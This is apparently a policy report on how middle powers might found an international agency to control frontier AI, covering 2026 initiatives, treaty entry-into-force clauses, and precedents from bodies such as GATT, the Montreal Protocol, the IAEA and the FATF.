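Norway and Finland have tried to begin without waiting for the United States or China, the two leading AI states. On September 21, 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI, their leaders published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Most of the governments supporting it are middle powers, meaning states other than those two that have some influence over AI.

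Twenty countries signed at the launch: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the UAE, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Australia and Canada. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. When the Dutch government published the call a day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Another government may have joined overnight, or Finland may have been counted twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. South Korea and Taiwan are also missing from the Finnish list, although they matter more to the chip supply than most of the countries on it.

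The signatories asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

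This request describes the agency's job more fully than any of OpenAI's statements did, but the word "explore" commits nobody to anything. The signatories didn't say who would belong or vote, though they addressed the request to all UN members, which suggests a universal body. They also didn't explain how anyone would know that a model had crossed a threshold. American and Chinese companies have the models most likely to cross one, and neither government signed. Of the six states that Stanford HAI credits with notable AI models in 2025, only Canada signed, and it had just one such model.

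Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica, WAICO and the Norwegian-Finnish call within four months, which suggests that none of them yet requires much of a government. The Norwegian-Finnish group is broader than a club of rich democracies, with two African members and several from the Gulf and Asia, but it has none from Latin America.

### From Paris to Manchester

France produced its own declaration on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Canada and Bahrain as the first governments to sign. All except France had signed in September. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but that day's list did not include Google or any Chinese developer.

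The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also accepted safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with independent experts checking compliance. The companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Still, middle powers got two leading American labs to make safety promises without going through Washington. The labs can drop those promises when keeping them becomes inconvenient, and they cannot commit the US government to anything.

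The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has a different plan. In September he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, to be reached during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026, drawing on reporting by Politico). He did not sign the Norwegian-Finnish call, and a broker may have reason to stay out of an appeal from one camp. But in November the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which creates no legal obligations, committed British and Norwegian ministers to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other.

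On November 30 Burnham named his goal a "Manchester Compact." The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four principles for it. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve good ends and be kept from bad actors. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might work inside the labs, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other governments. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants the compact agreed before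 he introduces a British AI law.

The United States and China both belong to the G20, which normally works by consensus, so either could block the compact. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Burnham needs both on board. Washington will be hard to persuade. On September 1 a White House official said the United States would press other G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Burnham seems to have allowed for this. He credited Trump with the word "guardrails," and none of his four principles mentions an institution. This may make the compact easier for Trump to accept, but it would leave creating an agency for later.

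Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) reports that Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who brought governments together on financial regulation after the 2008 crash. The 2009 London summit created the Financial Stability Board without a treaty. But the governments whose banks had just failed were at that summit and wanted help, whereas the American government doesn't currently think it needs protection from its AI companies.

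### What middle powers could use as leverage

If persuasion fails, a coalition would have to offer or withhold something that American and Chinese developers want. Its most famous asset is ASML's chipmaking equipment, and both the Netherlands and Germany, which supplies its mirrors, signed the September call. But the Dutch have already used most of this leverage against China. They have never let ASML ship its most advanced machines there, so their remaining leverage is over older machines, spare parts and servicing.

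Using ASML against the United States would be much more drastic. ASML sells its machines to chipmakers, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, not to American labs. A Dutch embargo would leave existing factories running, so it would affect the labs only after a year or more, and by then it would have hurt phone makers, carmakers and Europe's own data centers. Washington could also retaliate by withholding the American light sources that the machines need.

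Setting conditions on market access works faster. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign developers that sell in Europe, and other coalition members could copy its rules. But these rules would not cover a dangerous system that a lab trains and keeps for its own research, because the lab doesn't need to sell it in Europe.

Governments that host data centers can make inspections a condition of the building permit. The UAE, which signed in September, could try this, though its dependence on American chips limits how far it can go. Having researchers in the country gives a government even less control, because they can leave. But governments can hire researchers, and Britain's institute shows that a public body can build enough expertise for labs to want to work with it.

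Joint purchasing probably deserves more attention than it has had. Members could agree to buy AI for their hospitals, tax offices and armed forces only from developers that accept independent testing. They would need no treaty, and could start with next year's contracts. But if the best system for defending a hospital against hackers belonged to a company that refused testing, some members would buy it anyway.

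All these tools could provoke retaliation. Many of the countries that might exclude American AI would suffer if the United States cut off their access first, as it did with two Anthropic models in June.

### Two plans for a middle-power coalition

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement that uses this kind of pressure. Members would stop work toward superintelligence at home and accept checks on their compliance. They would restrict exports of AI-related resources to non-members and imports of non-members' AI services. If a non-member continued dangerous research, members would impose tariffs that could grow into a full embargo. As a last resort, they would claim a right of self-defense that covers cyberattacks, sabotage and possibly military action.

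The plan doesn't need the United States or China at the start. Each new member enlarges the market that outsiders lose access to, which gives the next country more reason to join. Amadori and colleagues expect the bloc to eventually grow large enough that even the two largest AI states would rather join than stay outside. The two states might also join because they had come to fear superintelligence themselves.

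This resembles Nordhaus's carbon club, except that the outsiders would be the world's two largest economies and would probably retaliate. The first few members would bear most of the cost of the sanctions while having the least effect. The threat of force is even harder to believe, because both targets have nuclear weapons and many of the likely members depend on one of them for protection. A clause threatening force might discourage more governments from joining than it deterred. The bloc would also take years to grow, while the two countries it is meant to stop are adding capabilities every few months.

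A memo from Uppsala University (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It describes mid-sized economies as stuck between adopting foreign AI, which leaves them dependent on whoever controls it, and limiting adoption, which could leave them permanently behind. Its third option is for these "AI bridge powers" to pool compute, energy, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models.

A coalition with its own frontier models would be harder to cut off and would have something to trade. The United States and China might then negotiate with it as a competitor. But the coalition's economies have so little compute that catching up would be expensive, and success would create a third frontier program for an agency to supervise. Building frontier models would be an awkward way to gain influence for a coalition that wants to slow development, unless it agreed in advance to stop its own project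 as part of a wider deal.

### What happened when small and middle powers banned weapons

Governments have made treaties over the objections of great powers before. The 1997 landmine ban began after UN talks, which required consensus, produced only limited restrictions. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. The United States joined the final negotiations and asked for changes, including an exception for Korea. The other governments refused to weaken the ban, so the United States did not join the treaty.

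Supporters of the 2017 nuclear weapons ban hoped to repeat this success. Their treaty passed by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands opposed, but every nuclear-armed state boycotted the talks.

| | Landmine ban | Nuclear weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | December 1997 | September 2017 |
| In force since | March 1999 | January 2021 |
| Parties | About 160 | More than 70 |
| Notable absentees | United States, Russia, China, India | All nine nuclear-armed states |
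| Members that had the weapon when they joined | Many | None |

The landmine ban did a lot of good without the great powers. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, though they have since risen. The ban may also have influenced some states that never joined. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, but it stopped exporting them before the treaty existed, and it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia, also outside the treaty, has laid them in Ukraine on an enormous scale.

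Because of that war, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty, and Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the same year, but they do not make up for losing five countries on a possible front line. Finland, Estonia and Latvia went on to sign the AI call in 2026. Their governments evidently still see value in international restraint, except when a threatening neighbor ignores it.

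The nuclear ban has had much less effect on the states outside it. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join, and all nine nuclear-armed states have continued to modernize their arsenals. Supporters expect the treaty to work slowly, by making the weapons less respectable, and some investors have stopped financing their makers. Kazakhstan, which belongs to the treaty, mines more uranium than any other country, but this gives it little leverage over states that already have warheads.

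An AI coalition without the United States and China would resemble the nuclear ban more than the landmine ban. Countries that gave up landmines had made, stored or laid them, so the treaty removed mines even though the United States and Russia stayed out. The September signatories have almost no frontier development to give up, and the states building the most advanced systems are absent. Stigma is also harder to apply to a training run, which happens out of sight, than to a minefield, whose victims campaigners can photograph. The company behind the training run may also be offering the public something useful.

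The nuclear comparison is too gloomy in one respect. AI companies, unlike nuclear weapons programs, need foreign customers, and their future models need chips that no single country can make alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had business reasons to be in Paris. A middle-power coalition could plausibly get American labs to accept its testing standards as a condition of selling abroad, years before it could stop a training run in the United States or China.

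## How many states must join before the agency begins work

The governments behind the Norwegian-Finnish call could start an agency without the United States or China only if its treaty allowed it to begin work without them. A treaty can be open to every state and still take effect after only a few ratifications, if its entry-into-force clause sets the threshold that low.

Negotiators have used four main kinds of clause. A simple count requires a fixed number of ratifications from any states. A count can also require some of the ratifications to come from named states, as in the IAEA's Statute. Under a share clause, the states that ratify must together account for a set share of the activity being regulated, such as emissions. The strictest kind requires every state on a list to ratify.

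A very low ratification threshold is easy to meet but may not achieve much. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains a draft AI treaty that would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. Malta and Barbados could bring it into force, but it would then bind only those two states.

### How long eight treaties took

| Treaty | What it needed to take effect | Time from opening for signature |
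|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute, 1956 | 18 states, including three of five named | Nine months |
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | The three states that negotiated it | Under three months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three named states and 40 others | 20 months |
| Ozone protocol, 1987 | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals | 15 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 65 states, then a wait of 180 days | Over four years |
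| Comprehensive nuclear test ban, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |
| Kyoto climate protocol, 1997 | 55 states, including industrialized ones with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide | Almost seven years |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | 55 states with 55% of world emissions | Under seven months |

The number of states required explains little about how long a treaty takes to enter into force. The Paris Agreement and the Chemical Weapons Convention needed similar numbers, but Paris took months and the chemical treaty took years. Governments could join Paris with a climate target they had chosen themselves, while joining the chemical treaty meant preparing new laws and letting inspectors into their chemical plants. An AI agency with inspectors would probably be closer to the chemical treaty.

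Requiring ratifications from named states briefly delayed the IAEA's start. The ratification dates in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) show that the number of ratifications passed 18 on July 16, 1957, when the Soviet Union was the only one of the five named states to have ratified. The United States, Britain, France and Canada all ratified on July 29, and the Statute took effect that day. If only the number of ratifications had mattered, the Statute would have taken effect 13 days earlier, without any of those four.

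The founders also saved time by starting preparations early. Seventy countries signed the Statute on its first day, October 26, 1956, according to Hansard (1957), the record of the British parliament. An annex that took effect the same day, before any country had ratified the Statute, set up a Preparatory Commission, which could pay its expenses with a loan from the UN. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement with little political difficulty.

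### How the test-ban treaty got its list

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear test explosions. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) describes the negotiations, which Johnson followed from Geneva. Several early proposals would have let the treaty enter into force fairly easily. Japan suggested 30 ratifications and Australia 60, while Sweden proposed 40, including the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. But Britain, Russia and China insisted that India, Israel and Pakistan must ratify too. The British ambassador argued that requiring only a certain number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join.

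Many governments negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not want its list of required ratifiers to name India, Israel and Pakistan alongside the five recognized nuclear powers, because this might seem to grant the three the same status. The negotiators therefore looked for a neutral category that included them. In May 1996 the chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed the 37 states that would host certain monitoring stations. He later said he had meant this as a placeholder, but Russia declared the provision final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the monitoring network. The final text instead requires ratification by 44 listed states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors.

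India had said for months that it would not join without a timetable for nuclear disarmament. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that countries insisting on India's inclusion "did not want the Treaty to enter into force." The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty anyway, by 158 votes to three, according to SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Pakistan followed.

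Of the 44 states, 35 have ratified. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* lists the other nine as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association. CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) reports that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026. Tonga isn't one of the 44, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to taking effect.

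The test ban treaty has still done some good. Its Preparatory Commission has worked since November 1996, and in 2006, with about 60% of the monitoring network built, 20 stations detected North Korea's first test. The five recognized nuclear powers have apparently kept to the ban, although Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. But the treaty's inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until it enters into force. An AI agency whose treaty had not entered into force could likewise collect evidence and develop tests for models, but it would have no right to enter a data center.

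### The hold-up problem

A state whose ratification is required can block the treaty for everyone else, or demand something in return for ratifying. This is called the hold-up problem. India blocked the test ban without getting the disarmament timetable it wanted. Russia gained more from its position under the Kyoto Protocol. The United States, with 36% of the industrialized countries' emissions, refused to ratify in 2001, which made Russia's 17% indispensable. Russia ratified in late 2004, some months after the EU had agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

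The arithmetic is simple. Under a share clause, a state can block the treaty by itself if

its share > 100% − the share required

and several states can block it together if their combined share passes the same mark. Kyoto required 55%, so the mark was 45%. Neither the United States nor Russia passed it alone, but together they had over 53%. Paris also required 55%, and the largest emitter, China, had only about 20% of the world total. No single government could stop it.

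Negotiators still accept the risk of a hold-up because being bound before a rival can look worse to them. The United States, for example, would not want a halt to bind its own labs while Chinese labs remained free. Pakistan had a similar worry about India, and British officials apparently thought Pakistan would sign the test ban if it knew the treaty could not bind it before it bound India.

A government can protect itself more simply by holding back its own ratification until its rival is ready. In September 2016 the American and Chinese presidents submitted their ratification documents for the Paris climate agreement together in Hangzhou. A list of required states adds protection mainly for a government that wants to ratify first. For rivals that are already talking, as the United States and China are, a joint ceremony would protect both nearly as well without giving any third country a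 veto.

A clause that is easier to meet can also put pressure on hesitant states. Once 65 states had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Clinton administration could warn the Senate that the treaty would take effect with or without the United States, and that the country would lose influence over decisions and appointments if it stayed out. The United States ratified days before the treaty took effect. Johnson concludes that flexible clauses may speed up ratification more than rigid ones. The chemical treaty fits this conclusion, but India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years. The pressure is much weaker on governments that expect to gain by staying out than on those that want a say in the organization.

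The test-ban negotiators considered several ways to keep a missing ratification from blocking the treaty. The United States suggested requiring only 95% of the listed states to ratify, or letting the states that had ratified meet after two years to waive the requirement, provided that all five recognized nuclear powers were among them. Mexico called the second idea "multi-hostage taking" because each of the five would keep its veto. Under the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, each state can waive the conditions for entry into force for itself and be bound at once. That works when each member arranges its own inspections with the IAEA, but it is awkward when members share one monitoring system. Austria proposed that states apply the test ban provisionally, but the United States objected that a provisional treaty would lack the legal force to deal with a suspected violation.

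### Two sample clauses for an AI agency

A clause by count might read:

*This agreement enters into force 30 days after the twentieth state has ratified it.*

A clause by share might read:

*This agreement enters into force 30 days after at least five states have ratified it, if together they host at least two-thirds of the world's AI compute according to the table in the annex.*

According to Epoch AI, the United States hosts 72% and China 10%, which leaves 18% for all other countries combined. The table applies both clauses to five possible groups of founders.

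| States that ratify | Compute they host | Twenty states | Five states with two-thirds of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 governments that launched the Norwegian-Finnish call | Under 18% | Starts | Does not start |
| WAICO's 38 signatories | 10% to 28% | Starts | Does not start |
| United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Over 72% | Does not start | Starts |
| United States, China and any three others | Over 82% | Does not start | Starts |
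| Every state except the United States | 28% | Starts | Does not start |

The count clause would let middle powers begin without either leader and with almost no frontier development under their rules. The share clause guarantees that the agency covers most of the world's compute from its first day, but it gives the United States a veto. Lowering the threshold hardly helps, because any threshold above 28% would still give it one. If the agreement needed the Senate's approval as a treaty, which takes a two-thirds vote, 34 senators could keep the agency from opening.

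The United States and four allies could satisfy the share clause without China. To make China's membership necessary, the founders would have to require a share of more than 90%. The United States and China together would then fall short, even with all of Europe's share of about 5% added. Founders who want China in from the start would do better to require its membership by name.

Governments would also argue over the figures, because different measures put China's share at about 5% to 15%. If the share were 15%, any threshold above 85% would prevent the agency from starting work without China. The ozone protocol avoided a continuing dispute by using 1986 estimates. A fixed table in an annex would do the same for AI, although negotiators would first have to agree on it.

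A better arrangement might divide the start into two stages. The agency would open after twenty ratifications and could then hire staff, collect incident reports and train inspectors. Any limit on frontier training would take effect only after the United States and China had both ratified. Middle powers could begin without anyone's permission, and neither leading state would have to stop while the other continued. Either could still block the limit indefinitely, but a limit without one of them would probably not last long.

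### Whether clubs are faster

People who say that a small club would be faster may mean that it would agree on a text sooner, or that the text would take effect sooner. The evidence that small groups agree sooner is mixed. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished the partial test ban in less than two weeks. But they had been trying for years to ban all tests, and they succeeded quickly once they left out underground explosions, because they could not agree on inspections for them. About 40 states took more than a decade to write the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas nearly 200 took four years to write the Paris Agreement. The content of a treaty seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of states negotiating it.

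The founding of the IAEA combined the two approaches. A small group of governments drafted the Statute, and a conference of 81 states revised and approved it in about five weeks. Including all states at the final stage therefore need not add years, if most of the drafting is done and the larger group is willing to accept the outline.

After signature, requiring few states to join helps only if those states want to. Three willing states brought the partial test ban into force in under three months, but any one of them could have stopped it by refusing to join. These eight treaties are too few to settle the question, and they leave out negotiations that never produced a text.

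Even the quicker treaties take effect slowly compared with the pace of AI development. The IAEA's statute took nine months to enter into force, longer than the average lead that Epoch AI estimated for American models over Chinese ones. Once in force, the rules for AI would need frequent changes. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed recent treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that the proposed compute thresholds are expected to be revised periodically as training methods improve. Some researchers they cite would revise them every couple of months.

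No ratification process can keep up with that, so an AI treaty also needs a fast amendment rule. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees to it by consensus, and no other member has to ratify it. With only the United States and China on the council at first, this could be very quick. But every other member would be accepting in advance any change those two governments later agreed on.

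## How small founding groups became near-universal organizations

A treaty that starts with few members can eventually include nearly all the world's states. The trade regime grew from 23 governments to 166 members, and the ozone protocol from about two dozen signatories to 198 parties. The case for a founding club rests partly on the hope that an AI agency would grow the same way. Whether it would do so depends on why outsiders joined the earlier bodies.

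### The trade regime

In December 1945, 15 countries began talks on cutting tariffs, the taxes that governments charge on imports. The group had grown to 23 by October 1947, when it signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). According to the WTO's *The GATT years*, the agreement's 45,000 tariff concessions affected about a fifth of world trade.

The same 23 governments were among more than 50 negotiating an International Trade Organization, whose charter extended to employment, investment and services. The larger group agreed on the charter in March 1948, but the US Congress opposed it, and in 1950 the American government gave up on ratification. GATT, which its founders had adopted only provisionally, then governed world trade for almost half a century. Its smaller membership was at most part of the reason it survived, because GATT also covered much less and the American government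 could put it into effect under powers Congress had already granted.

GATT's main attraction was a rule that members generally had to give one another their lowest tariffs. If Belgium persuaded the United States to cut its tariff on glass, Canada's glassmakers got the lower rate too. A newcomer gained better access to every member's market at once, so each new member gave the remaining outsiders more reason to join.

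The attraction of a growing membership explains only part of GATT's growth. WTO membership tables show that GATT had 128 members at the start of 1995, and that half had joined without negotiating. Most of these 64 were former colonies. The colonial power had accepted GATT on the colony's behalf, so after independence the new government could become a member without bargaining or a vote. Of the 22 countries that joined between 1961 and 1963, 19 joined this way.

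Some countries were slow to join GATT even though entry was free. Guinea became independent in 1958 but didn't join until 1994. Twelve other newly independent countries, including Algeria and the Bahamas, still hadn't joined in 1995 but were applying GATT informally. Members generally treated such countries as if they belonged, so these countries had little reason to hurry.

Then 24 countries joined GATT in 1993 and 1994, 19 of them by the route for former colonies. The timing suggests that governments wanted to use this easier route before the WTO replaced GATT and made every later applicant negotiate. That is a simpler explanation than the one in the WTO's history, which attributes the rush to a growing recognition that the trading system helped development.

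Politics mattered as well. In *Joining the Club*, Davis and Wilf studied when 144 countries applied between 1948 and 2014, and how long negotiations took for those that had to negotiate. They measured each country's political closeness to the members by its level of democracy, its alliances and its UN votes. Politically closer countries applied sooner and got in faster, while dependence on trade with members made no significant difference. Davis and Wilf acknowledge that such data cannot prove cause, but the histories of individual countries fit their account.

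In the 1950s the United States wanted its ally Japan in GATT and offered tariff cuts to members that made concessions to Japan. South Korea joined in 1967, while it still heavily protected its industries, after the group examining its application had met only three times. China applied in 1986, but members suspended the talks after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, and China did not join until 2001. Davis and Wilf calculate that China's trade in 2001 might have been more than twice as large if it had joined in 1989.

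The snowball effect is easier to see after 1995. Another 38 governments joined the WTO even though joining had become harder, and 22 economies were still negotiating to join in March 2026, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia*. Members accounted for 87% of world trade when the WTO opened (WTO, 2025), so most governments could not realistically stay out for good. Today's 166 members account for 98%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2026).

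The WTO's size has made it harder for members to agree on new rules. At a conference in March 2026, they failed to extend an exemption from customs duties for electronic transmissions or agree on a reform plan, as Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported. Meanwhile, 66 members adopted interim arrangements to bring their own e-commerce agreement into force, according to SUFE's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026). They hope to make it part of the WTO's rules later. A near-universal body may therefore still need small groups to adopt new rules first.

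### The ozone protocol

About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member had joined by 2009.

Members agreed from the start to penalize non-members. The original text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required each member to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. From 1993, developing-country members could not export the chemicals to non-members. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and, unless they objected to the list, stop importing those products from non-members. This threatened exporters of refrigerators and cars such as South Korea, which joined in 1992.

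Richer members faced an accounting rule instead of an export ban. The protocol capped each member's consumption, which it defined as

consumption = production + imports − exports

From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption. If a country made 100 tons, imported 10 and sold 30 to a non-member, its calculated consumption rose from 80 tons to 110, so it had to use less at home to keep the sale.

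Members lost fairly little by imposing these penalties, because they were already giving up the chemicals and some of their companies were developing substitutes to sell.

China and India still did not join. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay to repair it. The protocol already gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. In June 1990 members added a fund to cover the costs of switching, with $160 million for the first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries each have seven seats on the committee that runs the fund, so neither group can outvote the other.

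The penalties and the money came almost together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The import ban began in January 1990, according to the amended text published by UNEP, and members agreed on the fund only months later. China and India had large home markets and exported few of the affected goods, so the money probably mattered more to them than to South Korea.

The protocol also became stricter as it gained members, contrary to the usual trade-off between breadth and depth. The 1987 text aimed to halve the use of CFCs by about the end of the century, but members later decided to phase them out. The Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) has separate articles for later additions, such as the pesticide methyl bromide and the HFCs that replaced CFCs in many refrigerators. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical without another round of ratifications,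 but adding a new chemical requires one. Falling costs and better substitutes helped a great deal, because governments could accept stricter rules without giving up refrigerators.

### The IAEA

The IAEA nearly began as a closed club. When the Soviet Union rejected the idea of an atomic agency in 1954, Washington told Moscow it would go ahead anyway. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* describes how eight governments began negotiating a text in early 1955: the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and, a little later, Portugal. They planned to finish the text, open the agency, and only then invite other states.

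In July 1955, the Soviet Union agreed to take part and pledged 50 kilograms of uranium-235. Within weeks, the United States had sent the draft to every member of the UN and its specialized agencies. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the drafting group in February 1956, and the group, now twelve governments, finished in eight weeks.

The newcomers kept the structure of the earlier draft but changed some important details. India devised the formula for allocating Board seats by region, which the agency still uses, and added a phrase that narrowed the inspectors' rights. In September, 82 states met in New York to review the revised draft, and 81 of them signed the final text. Most of the draft survived because any change required a two-thirds vote and delegates had eight working days to propose amendments.

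Late in the negotiations, Thailand, apparently at American prompting, proposed letting any state ask the agency to inspect that state's own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this was naive because they believed no sensible government would ask. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections in the countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. If the eight had opened the agency first, as they had planned, the Statute might not have included this clause.

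In *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959), Bechhoefer wrote that virtually the entire world joined with enthusiasm. That was an exaggeration, because the founders had invited only members of the UN and its agencies. Fischer notes that the United States commonly used this formula to keep out communist China and East Germany.

Governments were enthusiastic because they expected nuclear power to make them prosperous and the agency to supply scarce uranium and technology. In return, a member's only firm duty was to pay its share of the costs. It had to accept inspections only if it took the agency's help.

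But the agency never controlled much that its members needed. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union for friends, and by the end of 1959 it had signed nuclear agreements directly with 42 countries. Knowledge spread even more freely. President Eisenhower had imagined the agency as the world's clearing-house for nuclear information, but Fischer recalled in a separate article that it was at first denied that role. Governments released a great deal of research at a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, where France even published its method for recovering plutonium from used fuel.

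The IAEA grew to about 180 members because joining required little of them and brought training and equipment. Only the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it much more influence over what its members did.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) spread its rules to almost every country while keeping its own membership small. It began in 1989 with 16 members: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other rich countries. By 1990 it had agreed on 40 recommendations against money laundering. FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), lists 38 members. Twelve of the 22 new members had joined by 1992, and the other ten were mostly large economies such as Brazil, Russia, China and India. Indonesia became the 40th member in 2023.

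Beginning in 1993, governments set up regional bodies that adopted the FATF's recommendations and checked whether their own members followed them. There are nine of these bodies, and by 2019 they and the FATF together covered 205 countries and territories. About 170 of those did not belong to the FATF, so they had committed to standards that only FATF members vote on.

Public lists put pressure on governments that fell behind. If the FATF names a country for weak controls, a bank in London might examine payments from that country more closely or stop handling them. The country's importers could then pay more to do business or lose suppliers, and complain to their government. Private banks apply most of the pressure, so FATF members don't have to impose a tariff. Governments can't escape this pressure by refusing to take part, because a country can come under review just for staying out of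 its regional body.

Between 2000 and 2007, the FATF listed 23 countries and territories and removed each one after it fixed its deficiencies. Under a newer process, the FATF had named 69 by February 2019, and 44 of these had made enough reforms to leave the list. Russia and Israel were on the first list in 2000 and later became members.

These figures come from the FATF's own anniversary history, which also describes the limits of this success. When the FATF and its regional partners assessed how well countries stop criminals from hiding behind companies, they rated 44% of the assessed countries low and 46% moderate, and gave none the top rating. The FATF concluded that countries had the laws but weren't using them effectively, so listing seems to be better at getting governments to pass rules than to enforce them.

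### The OECD, which stayed selective

The OECD opened in 1961 with 20 members and had 38 in 2021. A country can join only if all existing members agree to invite it. They have little reason to recruit widely, because they value working with governments that share their outlook. Outsiders can read most of the OECD's statistics and advice without joining, so membership would mainly give them status and a say in its decisions.

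Political ties have sometimes mattered more than economic strength here too. Davis and Pratt (2020), who examined membership in 231 economic organizations, point out that Turkey, a NATO ally of most of the other members, joined the OECD in 1961 although it had little to contribute to economic coordination.

When a club's rules spread but its membership stays small, outsiders have a reason to create a rival. Like the FATF, the OECD influences countries that it doesn't admit. More than 140 countries and territories take part in its program against corporate tax avoidance, but many developing countries resented how much the OECD had decided before they joined. In 2023 African governments led a successful effort at the UN to start work on a tax convention that every state could help write.

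### What separates the cases

| | Founders | Later members | What outsiders missed | Help with costs | How a state got in | Rival source of the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT and WTO | 23 | 166 | Lower tariffs | Lighter duties for poor countries | Negotiation; succession for former colonies until 1995 | None of similar size |
| Ozone protocol | About 24 | 198 | Trade in the chemicals | A fund and ten extra years | Ratification | None |
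| IAEA | 81 signatories | About 180 | Training and equipment | Technical assistance | Approval by members, after the founding | Direct deals with Washington or Moscow |
| FATF | 16 | 40; 205 in the network | Easy dealings with foreign banks | Training through regional bodies | Selection by members | None |
| OECD | 20 | 38 | Status and influence | Little | Unanimous invitation | UN bodies |

The trade regime, the ozone protocol and the FATF could all put outsiders at a disadvantage, which attracted members. The IAEA mostly couldn't, and it grew by requiring little of its members. A body that grows like this cannot easily make its members do more later, and the IAEA needed a second treaty to add obligations.

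Clear entry terms appear to matter less than one might expect. Any state could join the ozone protocol by ratifying it, which surely helped it grow, but GATT also grew large with no fixed conditions for most applicants. Without fixed conditions, GATT members could admit their friends easily and keep a rival waiting for 15 years. That may be tolerable in trade, but it would be dangerous if the rival had frontier AI labs.

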